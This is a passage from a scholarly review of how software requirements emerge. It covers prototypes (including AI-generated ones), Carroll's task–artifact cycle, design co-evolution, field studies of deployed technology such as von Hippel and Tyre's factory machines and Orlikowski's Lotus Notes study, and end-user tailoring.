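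The other system, CDIS, displayed information for air traffic control. Its developers used formal methods for most of the parts that researchers later compared, but worked out the user interface in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. After delivery, the interface needed 0.27 changes per module, compared with 0.12 for the formally specified parts. Formal specification might have prevented some of those changes, but the interface may have needed more changes whatever method its developers had used, because people tend to have more opinions about a screen than about the network code behind it.

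### Prototypes that AI generates

Language models have made prototypes much easier to build, so developers have less reason to choose between a prototype and a document. In *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces*, Kolthoff (2026) develops ways to generate interface prototypes from written requirements and to check automatically whether an interface satisfies them. With tools like these, the clinic's developers could write a paragraph about cancellations and watch a receptionist try the resulting screen the same morning.

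Recent experiments have mostly compared things other than prototypes and written specifications. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) compares four ways of producing a requirements document, using different combinations of group discussion and AI, but no prototype. The closest recent counterpart to the UCLA experiment is *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of generating mock-ups (pictures of a proposed system's screens).

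In August 2025, 24 designers and product managers from one software company used two design tools for 20 minutes each. They worked on a stress-management app for office workers and a weekend planner for parents. One tool, Google's Stitch, turned an open-ended prompt directly into polished screens. The other, MindSpan, was a research prototype built by Chen and colleagues. Participants first filled in a form about the user, the setting, the goal and the tasks, which was a little like writing a short specification. MindSpan then offered design questions with several possible answers before drawing rough screens.

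Participants gave MindSpan a median rating of 5.5 out of 7 for helping them consider ideas they would not have thought of themselves, compared with 4.0 for Stitch. Their ratings of whether the form or the prompt had guided them to aspects they might have missed did not differ significantly. This suggests that the choice of alternatives helped more than the form, but the tools differed in too many ways to be sure of this from the ratings.

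The form helped some people. One designer had not separated the user's tasks from the user's goal until they had to enter both on the form. But ten participants found it hard to start with the form, and one product manager did not want to think about such details "before visualizing something", so Boehm's "I'll know it when I see it" applies to professionals too.

After seeing Stitch's first screens, three participants asked for substantial changes: advanced filters, a dashboard and a map. They may not have formed these requirements until they saw the screens, although they could have had them in mind from the start. Stitch either ignored the requests or produced nothing relevant, though newer models may well do better. Participants using Stitch often adjusted details such as fonts, colours and layout, but none started again with a new prompt to try a different design.

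A polished prototype may therefore help people improve the design in front of them while making them less likely to ask for a different one. This fits Sutcliffe and Sawyer's doubts about how much prototypes can uncover. Chen and colleagues also cite a blind comparison with 92 participants, in which AI-generated prototypes matched human-made ones for usability but scored lower for originality. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who rely on generated starting points may explore less and produce more similar designs. Showing several alternatives may reduce the problem, but only if they really differ.

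Prototypes that are quick to generate may be least reliable where developers have the most to learn. In *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026), participants built interactive charts by describing them to a language model, which wrote the code. Participants generally believed that they reached a first prototype much faster this way, but quality declined as the tasks became more complex and personalised. A standard booking screen is easy to generate, but the clinic's developers would learn more from a prototype that handled its interpreters and patients who carry cards. Models are improving quickly, so this weakness may not last.

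Chen and colleagues' participants were designing for imaginary parents and office workers. They could learn from a mock-up what they themselves wanted, but no parent used the planner on a real Saturday. Making prototypes faster does not change this unless developers use the time they save to put the product into real use sooner.

### A prototype for work that has not begun

Ravid and Berry (2000), in *A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements*, describe the development of the Target Scene Generator, an infrared simulator with more than 200,000 lines of code. Its customers had trouble saying what they needed because the system would completely change how they worked and give them tools they had never used. After several frustrating attempts to finish the specification, the developers built a throwaway prototype, which exposed major misunderstandings and many contradictory requirements.

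It also caused a problem that the UCLA experiment was too short to reveal. During an outside review, Ravid used the prototype to answer questions about the system. A reviewer asked where this information was written down, and some of it was not written down anywhere. Later programmers could not simply copy the prototype either, because some of its behaviour was accidental or left over from ideas the team had dropped. Ravid and Berry recommend that developers record beforehand which requirements a prototype is meant to show. Ravid got better results when he tried this on the nearly finished project, but they acknowledge that he may have improved because he had already done the work once.

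The developers realised early on that the prototype would not reveal every requirement and that users would discover more very soon after the first version went into service. Users could see their new tools in the prototype, but it could not give them experience of the new way of working.

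## Analyses of how tools and tasks change each other

In the task–artifact cycle, people's work gives designers the requirements for a new tool, and the tool then changes the work, which creates new requirements. In *Evaluation, Description and Invention* (1988), John Carroll, then a researcher at IBM, credits the idea to a paper he wrote with Robert Campbell. By "artifact" he means something people have made, usually software.

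Jackson's notation can describe one turn of the cycle. On the day the clinic's software goes live, suppose that

E₀, S₀ ⊢ R₀

so that the software does everything the clinic requires of it. After six months of quick rebooking, patients will no longer wait a fortnight for another appointment, so E₀ has become E₁, and R₀ has become R₁, which includes same-day rebooking. The developers now need an S₁ that delivers R₁ in the new circumstances, and once the clinic uses S₁ the circumstances may change again.

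Carroll claims that any artifact "fundamentally alters the tasks for which it was designed". If he is right, the cycle supports the strong reading of Humphrey's principle for every new tool.

### From typewriter to desktop to rooms

In 1981, Carroll's group at IBM began studying secretaries learning to use word processors. Until then, most people who edited text on a computer had been programmers revising code. Early word processors resembled typewriters so that secretaries could apply what they already knew about typing.

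Carroll argues that these systems changed office work and prepared people for electronic calculators, calendars, mail and databases. A typewriter is a poor model for a calendar or a mailbox. The first turn of the cycle led from the typewriter to the desktop, a screen with folders, stationery and a waste basket, which suited the wider range of tasks better.

People then had new problems with desktop systems. Carroll and Mazur studied people new to Apple's Lisa, an early desktop computer. To get a fresh sheet of stationery, users selected a pad and chose "Tear Off" from a menu. Some tried to tear the sheet off with a quick sweep of the pointer, but they soon corrected this mistake on their own. Users had more trouble with folders, because they had to tear each new one off a "folder pad". Later desktop products had a Make New Folder command instead.

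The second turn ended with new ways to organise the screen. Card and Henderson based a system called Rooms on an analysis of which services and data people typically use at the same time. Carroll and two colleagues proposed "task paths" for a similar purpose. Carroll reports that studying what people did with desktop systems helped to define both.

Rooms fits the cycle better than the folder pad. People in paper offices already needed new folders, and Lisa's designers guessed wrong about how users would look for one. An afternoon's test with a prototype would probably have exposed the mistake. But the need for Rooms looks like an induced requirement, because people working with typewriters didn't have many separate services to arrange on a screen.

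Even there, changes in office work may not be the whole explanation. Carroll mentions that the word processors in the early studies had small, low-resolution monochrome displays. A detailed desktop interface would have been hard to draw on them, so better screens may explain its arrival just as well as changed tasks do. Offices might also have adopted electronic mail even if no word processor had imitated a typewriter.

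### Scenarios and claims

If every tool changes the work, designers will want to know how before they build it. In a review of his field in *Human-Computer Interaction*, Carroll (1997) describes two aids, one of which is the scenario, a short account of a particular person using a system to do something. Designers often write a scenario around a single requirement, work out a partial solution and test it before moving on. They sometimes radically revise the project's goals in the process.

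A claim names a feature of the system together with its likely good and bad consequences for the user. Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson treat a whole system as a collection of such claims about what its users need, can do and will try to do. One of Carroll's examples concerns software for writing programs:

| Feature | Possible good consequences | Possible bad consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Animated demonstrations from which newcomers can teach themselves | Learners may find them motivating and may learn which goals are appropriate | Learners may become passive, or may take up goals that are too difficult or unproductive, such as altering the demonstration itself |

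The last entry is a very small example of the cycle, because nobody could want to alter the demonstration before it existed. Designers can still anticipate this wish and watch for it when people try each version. Carroll recommends using an analysis of a design's goals and trade-offs in this way, to decide what to look for in user tests.

The clinic's developers could have written a claim about the white gaps. It would list as a benefit that receptionists can see free time at a glance and offer it to somebody, and as a drawback that patients who get these slots may come to count on them. A manager who read about the drawback could have planned for same-day rebooking before anyone complained. But the format can only encourage people to look for consequences, and somebody still has to think of them. Claims are therefore likely to work best for effects that designers have already seen with similar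 systems.

Designers can also simulate a system that does not exist yet. Carroll describes how the industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss, working on aeroplane interiors for Lockheed, built a mock-up in a Manhattan warehouse and hired a full flight of "passengers" to spend ten hours in it. They stowed their luggage, ate meals and used the lavatories, which gave the designers concrete requirements for seats, storage and door latches. The mock-up was much closer to real use than a drawing, but it could reveal only what people need on one flight, not what they come to expect after years of flying.

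### When the problem changes during design

Requirements can also change before anybody uses the product, because designers revise their view of the problem as they try out solutions. Maher and Poon (1995), in *Co-evolution of the fitness function and design solution for design exploration*, built this into a genetic algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, scores them, and makes new ones by combining and varying the best. Programmers usually fix the scoring rule, or fitness function, in advance. Maher and Poon objected that practical design rarely works this way, and made the fitness function part of the coded description that the program varies, so that the criteria and the designs changed together.

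The following year, Maher and Poon's *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution* (1996) presented the idea as a model of design exploration. One difficulty is that a program that can change its own criteria could score well by choosing easy ones, as human designers can too.

Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, looked for co-evolution in human designers. They gave nine industrial designers, with 5 to 20 years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers worked alone and thought aloud while two cameras recorded them. When they asked about a topic such as materials or passengers' opinions, an experimenter gave them an information sheet on it.

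In the 26th minute, one designer thought of replacing the litter bins with a hole in the floor. He then remembered that the train's toilets were already a kind of litter system, and was shocked to learn that they emptied straight onto the rails. He decided to change that too, and began designing a container that would suck in and compress litter. Another designer noticed in the 20th minute that the brief referred to a litter *system*, so he expanded his task to include getting litter off the train. He later returned to the existing method of emptying the bins, and he dropped an idea for building the bin into a seat because he was short of time.

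All nine designers also decided that passengers' newspapers should go somewhere separate. Dorst and Cross use this idea to show how co-evolution works:

1. A designer explores the problem and notices a pattern in part of it. Here, newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, passengers left them on luggage racks, cleaners complained about them, and the railway wanted to recycle.
2. The pattern suggests part of a solution, which is to keep newspapers out of the bins.
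3. The designer develops the solution, perhaps as a rack attached to each bin or one at the end of the compartment.
4. The solution changes the designer's view of the problem, and the designer checks the new view against earlier ideas and adjusts the design.

All nine designers considered the newspaper idea original, but 21 students who had earlier worked on the same assignment had all thought of it too. Since all thirty people used the same information sheets, the requirement was probably already implicit in them. The toilets are a better example of a solution producing a new goal, because the designer became interested in them only after imagining a hole in the floor.

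Five design teachers rated the finished concepts from 1 to 10. The concept with the hole in the floor received the highest average for creativity, 7.6, and the one by the designer who had enlarged and then reduced his task received the highest overall, 7.0. These ratings cannot show whether redefining the problem leads to better designs, because all nine designers reinterpreted the assignment in some way. The seat idea was dropped for lack of time, and no passenger used any of the designs. The study shows that designers change their goals as they work, but not that the new goals match anyone's requirements.

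Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball (2013), in *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, found regular episodes of co-evolution in teams too, often started by the team's leader. The idea has since spread widely, and DiscoverLLM, a recent project on language-model assistants, draws on it. However, Crilly (2021), in *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers use the term for several distinct concepts, which had not been critically reviewed. Two studies that report co-evolution may therefore have observed different things.

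### From minutes to decades

Dorst (2019), in *Co-evolution and emergence in design*, extends the idea from single sessions to whole projects and successive products. In his main example, new safety rules in the late 1980s stopped manufacturers from attaching a child's bicycle seat to the luggage rack, so a design agency attached its seat to the bicycle frame instead. The prototype passed early stationary tests, but in a moving test with an 18-kilogram load, about the weight of a six-year-old, it bent the frames of some bicycles. The agency solved the problem by moving the lower attachment points nearer to the axle.

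The failure also led the agency to reconsider what the seat was for. The designers had calculated how long it should last from the number and spacing of children in a family. But parents sell these seats when their children outgrow them, so a seat could pass through several families over as many as 20 years. In Jackson's terms, the designers had a wrong E. The designers improved the coating on vulnerable parts and made it easier for parents to see when the seat was not properly attached. The manufacturer later added a front seat for smaller children and several car seats to its range.

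Dorst distinguishes requirements and solutions that become known from those that start to exist, and thinks that creative design almost always involves the second kind. His own example, a child seat, does not fit this very well. Child seats already had a large second-hand market, so the need for one that outlasts a single family presumably existed before the agency thought about it. The designers noticed this need because of a crisis during testing, but they might also have noticed it by visiting a few people selling used seats.

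Ideas about a problem can change within minutes in a design session, while Carroll's two turns of the cycle took several years. The changes in Carroll's offices also altered the work people did, whereas the trains and their passengers stayed the same when the designer in the laboratory began to think about toilets. The sessions therefore support Swartout and Balzer's argument that specifying and building overlap, but they provide little evidence about the strong reading of Humphrey's principle.

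### What would count against the cycle

Carroll relied on case studies because he thought laboratory experiments came too late and answered too few questions about why one design was better. Researchers who compared programming styles in the laboratory, for example, published evidence for structured programming in 1979, when it was already established practice. He wanted researchers to interview and record people doing real work, over a long enough period to rule out passing effects, and to look for requirements that designers could still act on.

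That is a sensible way to find requirements, but a poor way to establish where they came from, because in hindsight each product in a series can nearly always be described as a response to needs that the last one created. Two tools from Carroll's own circle illustrate the problem. *A View Matcher for learning Smalltalk* (Carroll, Singer and colleagues, 1990) presented software that helps people learn the programming language Smalltalk by displaying several linked views of a running program. A year later, *A view matcher for reusing smalltalk classes* (Rosson, Carroll and Sweeney, 1991) presented a version for programmers who want to build existing code into a new design. Programmers probably wanted to reuse code before either tool existed, since Rosson and colleagues describe reuse as a prime attraction of languages like Smalltalk. Yet the second tool could also be described as a turn of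 the cycle, in which people learned the language and then needed help with reuse.

These analyses lack evidence of what would have happened without the tool. Field studies that follow a workplace before and after it gets a new system come closer to providing that evidence, but they often do not include a similar workplace without the system for comparison.

Suppose a company owns twelve clinics and installs booking software in six of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Beforehand, an observer records how staff at all twelve handle cancellations and how long patients expect to wait. If patients at the six clinics still using paper also start asking for same-day rebooking, perhaps because their dentists offer it, the software is probably not the main cause. If staff with the software still do the same tasks after a year, and nobody asks for anything the observer hadn't heard before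 the installation, the cycle has not occurred at those clinics. One well-documented case like this would refute Carroll's claim about *any* artifact, but not the more modest claim that tools often change tasks.

The observer would have to decide in advance what counts as a changed task. If typing a name instead of writing it counts, no result could count against the cycle. Carroll complained that psychologists test whether an effect exists but forget to ask whether it is large enough to matter. His account of the typewriter and the desktop leaves the same question open because it doesn't measure how much office work changed. Embedded systems such as the washing machine's controller would be a good place to look for counterexamples.

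## Field studies of unplanned uses of deployed technology

*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) traces the problems that users found after two factory machines were put to work, which comes close to counting the new needs that each machine created. Carroll's history of office software doesn't include such a count for the tools it covers.

A large computer manufacturer had built both machines for its own factories, to automate attaching large integrated circuits to circuit boards. The job starts with dots of solder paste, some no bigger than a full stop, wherever a component's metal legs will touch the board. The solder paste profiler scans the board with a laser to check the position, amount and shape of each dot. The component placer, a robot arm guided by a camera, then sets each component down with its legs on the dots, and an oven melts the paste.

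The first profiler had been in service for 18 months when the study began, and the first placer for two years. In interviews, von Hippel and Tyre learned of 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and had been diagnosed. Users or developers had known about five of them before installation. For example, the placer was supposed to handle every board without extra setup, but the developers could not achieve this in time and agreed with the users to deal with it later.

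The other 22 problems surprised everyone. For each one, von Hippel and Tyre identified the information that would have let the engineers prevent it, then asked where that information was during the machine's design.

| Where the information was during design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but the designers did not know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the designers' hands, but they did not use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
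| Nowhere yet: the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: other factory engineers created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

### Yellow boards and slipping components

The placer's camera navigates by metal patterns on the surface of the board. Factory staff had given the developers sample boards, all green, and the camera worked well with these in the laboratory. In the factory it sometimes failed, and the developers who came to investigate found that it failed on light yellow boards. The staff had always known that boards varied in colour but had not realised that this would interest the developers, who had not thought to ask.

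In Jackson's notation, the developers' E was false because it assumed that all boards are green. One could also call the problem an unstated requirement that the camera work with yellow boards. Either way, somebody in the factory could have supplied the missing information. Interviewees told von Hippel and Tyre that this was true of all five problems in the table's first row.

The engineers would still have found it hard to know what to ask. A circuit board has many properties, including shape, weight, chemical composition and flexibility, and most of them never cause trouble. Colour became relevant only when the engineers decided to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only when they chose a camera and lighting that could not pick out the metal against it. Even a careful list of questions written at the start of the project would probably have left out colour. The engineers would have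 had a better chance of discovering the problem if they had gone back to the factory with new questions after each major design decision.

Asking users questions would not have helped with the ten problems in the second row. The placer's designers knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested the machine with adhesive tape because using solder in the laboratory would have meant complying with expensive rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slid sideways whenever their legs came down on the side of a mound of paste. The designers had all the facts but had not worked out what would follow from them. Almost half of the surprises were of this kind, so counting only what users failed to mention would badly understate how much designers learn from putting a machine into use.

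Von Hippel and Tyre found the same process behind all 22 discoveries and call it interference finding. They compare it to a way of flattening metal, in which an engineer rubs the metal against a perfectly flat block covered in ink. The ink marks every high spot, so nobody has to guess where they are. Similarly, running a machine in a factory produces an obvious failure wherever the two do not fit, and people can then trace the failure to its cause. Where they investigate also matters, because different settings contain different clues to a problem, as Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found in a later study of new factory equipment, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*. The developers of the placer had to visit the factory to learn about the yellow boards.

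### Problems that did not exist during design

More study during the design stage would not have uncovered the causes of the remaining seven problems, because those causes did not exist yet. Some months after the profiler went into service, engineers working on another part of the production process thinned the plastic film that covers each board so that flux, a substance used in soldering, would spread more evenly. More of the profiler's laser light then passed through the film and bounced off metal inside the board, and the profiler sometimes registered that metal as the surface. The profiler did not cause the change in film, so the requirement to work with thinner film was not induced. It is one of the requirements that Sommerville calls mutable. The other problem in the table's last row also led to a mutable requirement.

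The remaining five problems came from the machines' users. One concerned the coordinates that set where the placer puts each component. Operators and designers had assumed that anyone who needed to adjust a position would type in new coordinates. Once the placer was in the factory, operators found that they had to make adjustments all the time and that retyping was a nuisance. They discovered a command several menus down that moved a component by a given amount. They started using it, then asked the designers for a version that was easier to reach.

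The operators' request for a better command could be an induced requirement, since nobody had coordinates to adjust until the machine arrived. It could also be an unformed one, which they would have recognised if they had spent a day in the laboratory setting up one new board after another. Von Hippel and von Krogh have since argued that people solving problems informally often discover a need and its solution together. The operators seem to have noticed the nuisance first, but they would have had little reason to ask for a better command if they had not already found a poor one.

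The study therefore contains about five unstated requirements and at most five induced ones. Only those five induced requirements could support the strong reading of Humphrey's principle. The information behind 15 of the 22 surprises was available all along. Von Hippel and Tyre list several ways to use such information early, including more realistic simulation, engineers who have seen similar machines fail, and designs with a margin of safety, all of which cost money. They expect the designers of a nuclear power station to pay for a great deal of this work, and the designers of most other products to leave some faults to be found in the field.

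These are small numbers from one company, and the way the researchers chose problems probably led them to undercount the induced ones. They counted a problem only if users noticed it, people thought it worth repairing and somebody had found the cause. If an operator gradually came to want something new from the placer but never thought of its absence as a fault, the study would not have counted it. The machines also had narrow jobs, and software that people can use in many ways gives them more room to invent new uses.

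### How one change led to another at Zeta

In *Evolving with Notes*, Orlikowski (1995) studied the customer-support department of Zeta (a pseudonym), an American software company with about 1,000 employees, two years after the department had adopted a new system. The department's specialists answered telephone calls, and one call could take several hours of research. Their old database was so awkward that, by one manager's estimate, about half of all calls never got into it. In 1992 the department bought Lotus Notes, a product for sharing databases and messages within a group, and used it to build a system for tracking calls. Managers wanted only a better record of who had called and what had happened.

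Orlikowski interviewed 37 people in the second half of 1994 and sat beside specialists as they took calls. By then the department was working quite differently, and some of the changes had led to others.

The managers had planned for specialists to record every step of their work on a call as they did it. These records let anyone in the department follow a call's progress from their desk. Managers realised that a call no longer had to stay with whoever picked up the phone, so they put junior specialists on the "front line" to answer all calls and gave each junior a senior partner to take over the hard ones. But the juniors held on to their calls. Some worried about burdening their partners, and others wanted to learn or felt that passing a call on was a cop-out. The managers therefore made one senior specialist in each of the department's two groups an intermediary, who watched the incoming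 calls and reassigned those that had got stuck. One intermediary told Orlikowski that the job could not have existed under the old system, because it depends on seeing calls as they come in.

Orlikowski sorts such changes into planned and emergent ones, and puts the partners under emergent even though managers introduced them on purpose. Orlikowski and Hofman (1997), in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, use three categories, which fit the case better:

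- An anticipated change is one that people plan in advance and that happens as they intended. Recording each step of a call was anticipated.
- An emergent change arises out of everyday work without anyone having planned it. Specialists at Zeta began reading each other's open calls and adding suggestions that nobody had asked for.
- An opportunity-based change is one that people had not planned at the outset but introduce deliberately when something unexpected makes it possible or necessary. The partners and the intermediaries were both changes of this kind.

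These categories describe how a change came about, not whether anybody needed it beforehand. The department had grown from 10 specialists in 1990 to 50, and calls had risen sharply. A manager who saw a demonstration in 1991 of calls moving from one desk to another might well have wanted the feature immediately. The partnerships could therefore reflect a need that already existed but that nobody had formulated. The growing department might also have divided its staff into two lines whatever software it used.

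Searching the records is a clearer case of an induced requirement. Under the old system, searches were slow and often unhelpful. The new database grew from about 4,000 calls in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later, and specialists estimated that they could resolve between 35% and 75% of their calls just by searching it. Then the search server broke down for two days. More experienced specialists suggested opening a manual or trying to reproduce the customer's problem, but many of the newer ones did not know what to do because they had learned the job with the search available. The department now needed a search that was always available, although two years earlier it had managed with a bad one. The requirement grew gradually as the records piled up and new people joined, much as the clinic's patients came to count on same-day rebooking.

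### The same software in other hands

Researchers call it appropriation when users adapt a technology to purposes or practices that its designers did not plan. Orlikowski's later article on a two-year study of one organisation, *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time*, describes people appropriating a new technology into their work and then experimenting with it. *An Improvisational Model for Change Management* similarly describes the changes at Zeta as a department adapting the technology to its own needs. In a theoretical paper, Orlikowski (2000) argues that people create structures through their repeated use of a technology, and that these structures then shape their later use. On this view, predicting what a group will need from a system requires knowing both the system's features and the habits and expectations the group has built up around them.

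Zeta comes close to a test of this, because several groups had versions of the same software. In 1993 and early 1994 the company gave its tracking system to support offices in Britain, continental Europe and Australia. The American specialists expected a colleague to search the database and do some research before passing a call on. Overseas offices often passed calls on untouched and could take days or even weeks to answer a question about them, which exasperated some of the Americans. The software let the Americans see the history of a call from another continent, but it could not give the overseas offices the research habits that made such a history useful.

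The company's own programmers appropriated Notes least. Zeta built them bug-tracking databases linked to the support department's records. The programmers saw bug tracking as a distraction from building the product, had little time to learn a new system and thought their old home-made one was better at analysing data. One tried copying the data back into the old software to draw graphs. The programmers mainly wanted to sort and count bugs, while the support department's main purpose for the system was to keep a shared history.

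The overseas offices had fewer specialists and less expertise, and the programmers had a different job, so habits may explain only part of the contrast. Even so, the contrast makes it hard to attribute a single set of requirements to Notes. A developer who had watched only the American specialists would have concluded that people given a shared database start helping each other, and might have wrongly predicted the same for other offices.

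Whyte (2010) returns to Orlikowski's account and asks how far this kind of mutual adaptation can go, given that a firm is only one of the organisations that shape a technology, and often not the most powerful. Zeta's support department had the advantage of its own developer, who could build what the specialists asked for. Staff at a clinic that rents its booking software from a large supplier may have to adapt their work to the software because they can't change it.

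### Why the changes slow down

Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, found that users in three manufacturing and service organisations changed new technology at an uneven rate. People explored and modified a technology for a fairly short period after it arrived, and then their use of it became routine. Later changes came in bursts, when something unusual happened or users made a new discovery. A companion article, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, reports that effort and attention often drop dramatically after the first few months.

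*Forces Underlying Patterns of Technological Adaptation in Multiple Service Environments* (Orsoni, 1996), a thesis that Tyre supervised, gives five possible explanations for this pattern of changes coming in bursts. Stopping work to fix things is expensive, so people save up problems and deal with them together. They watch a new machine closely and a familiar one much less. They also need a quiet period after each change to tell its lasting effects from the disruption it caused before they try another. Some changes work only when made together. Finally, whether bursts are visible may partly depend on the scale of observation, because many separate bursts across a large organisation can add up to what looks like steady improvement.

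Under any of these explanations, users may still have unmet needs. Tyre and Orlikowski conclude that the technology and the work around it tend to become fixed together, with some problems still unresolved. Suppose the clinic's receptionists work around the missing interpreter field by sticking a list of names to the monitor. After six months the list is part of the job, and nobody mentions it when the developers ask how things are going. The task–artifact cycle can stop in this way for lack of attention, even though the clinic still has requirements that its software does not meet.

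The early burst also seems to differ in kind from what follows. Von Hippel and Tyre report that most clashes between the machines they studied and existing factory conditions came to light within a month of installation, while improvements that users thought of through experience came later. The date of a complaint is therefore a clue to its origin, but not proof. If a company collects feedback for the first month and then moves its developers to another project, it will mostly hear about things it could have found out beforehand, and the developers will have left by the time users start to want something new.

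At Zeta, people kept changing the system for longer than a few months. The links to the overseas offices and the programmers came after about a year, as did a training database that senior specialists put together from old calls. With the database, new recruits were answering the phone within five or six weeks instead of eight. Notes was unusually easy to modify, and tailoring, in which users themselves change a system after delivery, is one way to keep such changes going. *An Improvisational Model for Change Management* lists two conditions for working this way: dedicated resources, and a good fit between the technology, the organisation and its approach to change. *Information technology-enabled change*, a later case study, found improvised changes in a more hierarchical organisation as well, so a friendly department like Zeta's may not be essential. That study too found that the changes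 depended on continuing support.

Von Hippel and Tyre suggest that designers "can never get it right", because users will always keep learning. Five problems in two years are limited evidence for that claim. A more cautious conclusion is that use can keep creating requirements for at least a couple of years, but people act on them only when somebody has the time and the means.

### Missing cases and unwelcome uses

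All of this evidence comes from technology that stayed in use. Orlikowski returned to Zeta because an earlier study had found its adoption of Notes a success. She cites several other studies in which similar software ran into trouble, for example because of poor training or mistaken expectations. A department that gave up on Notes after three months could not have been studied in its second year of use. The Zeta study therefore shows that a new system can lead to a chain of useful changes, but not how often this happens.

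Uses that people try and then drop are even harder to find. Specialists at Zeta planned to publish edited records so that customers could look up answers, possibly over the internet, but the plan stalled because nobody had time to edit them. We know about the plan because Orlikowski happened to interview people while they still hoped to carry it out. A researcher who arrived five years later might have heard nothing of it. In most workplaces, researchers hear only about the unplanned uses that worked, though detailed logs, such as the records of coding-agent sessions, could preserve more of the abandoned ones.

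An owner may need to discourage an unplanned use even if it is popular. The records at Zeta became so valuable that other departments asked for access. Managers were reluctant to grant it, especially to sales staff. A specialist knows that an answer that worked for one customer may be wrong for the next, but a salesperson might assume it is always right. The records also contained wrong guesses and unfinished work, which outsiders could have used to blame people. Specialists were already choosing their words carefully because colleagues could read the records. If the whole company had been able to read them, specialists might have written less, which would have made the records less useful for answering calls.

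Another problem was that some junior specialists in the department had started reading out whatever fixes a search turned up, hoping that one would work and the customer would not call back. A log of their searches would have looked like enthusiastic use. A designer who interpreted it that way might have added a button to send the customer all the suggested fixes at once, but the department needed a way to tell which fixes a customer had confirmed.

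The way the managers handled one request suggests a better approach. A regional office wanted access to the database to find out what its clients were calling about. A manager instead asked for a list of the clients and spent about 20 minutes a week picking out their calls and faxing them to the office. When the office complained that the faxes were unreadable and asked again for access, the manager emailed the same information. The office genuinely needed to know about its own clients' problems, but it had assumed that this required access to everyone's records.

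## Design research on systems that users can keep changing

Few workplaces have their own developer, as Zeta's support department did, so some researchers proposed software that users could keep changing themselves. Austin Henderson and Morten Kyng named the idea in the subtitle of a 1991 chapter, "Continuing Design in Use". Fischer and Ostwald (2002) cite that chapter in *Seeding, Evolutionary Growth, and Reseeding* when they describe users as "designers in use", who modify their systems to suit their own purposes.

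Gerhard Fischer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, developed the idea into what he calls meta-design. A meta-designer creates the conditions for users to design by building software they can alter and arranging the help and recognition that make them willing to alter it. In *Meta-Design*, Fischer and Giaccardi (2004) distinguish design time, when developers build for the world as they imagine it, from use time, when people discover how the real world differs. They recommend "underdesign", in which developers leave part of the solution open and provide tools for finishing it. Underdesign doesn't save developers work, because the tools are hard to build.

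Their example of a closed system is SimCity, a game in which the player runs a city. The game's designers provided only one way to reduce crime, which is to add police stations, so a town planner cannot try spending more on social services instead.

Meta-design starts from the premise that developers can't fully anticipate how people will use a system, which is close to Humphrey's principle. The SimCity example supports only the weak reading of that principle, since one conversation with a planner would probably have brought up social services. But leaving a design open can be worthwhile whether or not someone could have found a requirement earlier, because it makes late requirements easier to meet.

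### Seeding, growth and reseeding

Fischer and his colleagues describe the life of such a system as a repeating cycle:

1. Seeding: developers and future users build a first version together. They make it as complete as they can, but expect gaps.
2. Evolutionary growth: people use the system for their own work and add to it as they go, without the developers' direct involvement.
3. Reseeding: when the additions become hard to manage, developers and users reorganise them and decide what to keep. The result is the seed for the next cycle.

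Open-source programs often develop in a similar way. Volunteers add patches for a while, and then somebody has to produce a major new version that combines them coherently.

Fischer and Ostwald tried the cycle with DynaSites, their system for building websites that users can extend. It provided discussion forums, a shared glossary, a shared bibliography and a page about each member. The software created many of the links between these automatically, so a term in a student's comment could lead to its definition. In spring 2000 they used DynaSites to teach a university course on how new media would affect learning, design and collaboration. Students posted their answers to questions about the readings and stored their project work on the site. Each class was supposed to build on what earlier classes had left.

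By the end of the semester, the course's site had 362 entries. Many answers contained interesting ideas, but students had almost always kept the default title, so one discussion could have up to 25 entries with titles like "Re: Assignment 7". Students rarely linked related entries. They also typed references and key terms into their comments without adding them to the shared list or glossary, so the software could not link them. Fischer and Ostwald concluded that the material was meaningful to the students who had written it but not to anyone else.

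The students had little reason to write clearer titles, because they knew what their own entries were about and the people who would need the titles had not enrolled yet. A system that grows through its current users' contributions tends to serve those users, and one purpose of reseeding is to correct this. Fischer and Ostwald suggest making an index of each topic that points to the old entries without changing them, because an entry can lose its meaning outside its original discussion. However, they had not yet involved any students in reseeding, since a semester was barely long enough to get students used to the rest of the approach. The course is therefore good evidence that a growing system becomes untidy, but not that users will help tidy it.

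### Three levels of tailoring

In 1997 the computer scientist Anders Mørch distinguished three levels of tailoring, based on how deeply users change a system. Each could help the clinic's receptionists stop forgetting about interpreters.

| Level | What the user does | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Customising | Chooses among options that the developers provided | A receptionist renames a spare field "Interpreter" |
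| Integrating | Combines existing functions in a new way | She makes a rule that emails the agency whenever someone fills in the field |
| Extending | Adds new code | A colleague who can program adds a search for times when the doctor, the patient and an interpreter are all free |

Each change depends on something the developers did earlier. They had to foresee that the clinic would want to record something they had not thought of, and leave a spare field for it, though they did not have to foresee that the field would be used for interpreters. In *Tailoring as Collaboration*, Mørch and Mehandjiev (2000) therefore describe tailoring as a long-term, indirect collaboration that developers begin by building the system and users continue by changing it.

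### Who tailors, and what for

Wendy Mackay studied how people customised software at Project Athena, a network of more than 1,000 workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Staff could change their fonts, menus, screen layouts and keyboard commands, and they kept these choices in files that colleagues could copy. For *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (Mackay, 1991), she interviewed 51 staff members, from secretaries to systems programmers, over four months and examined their files.

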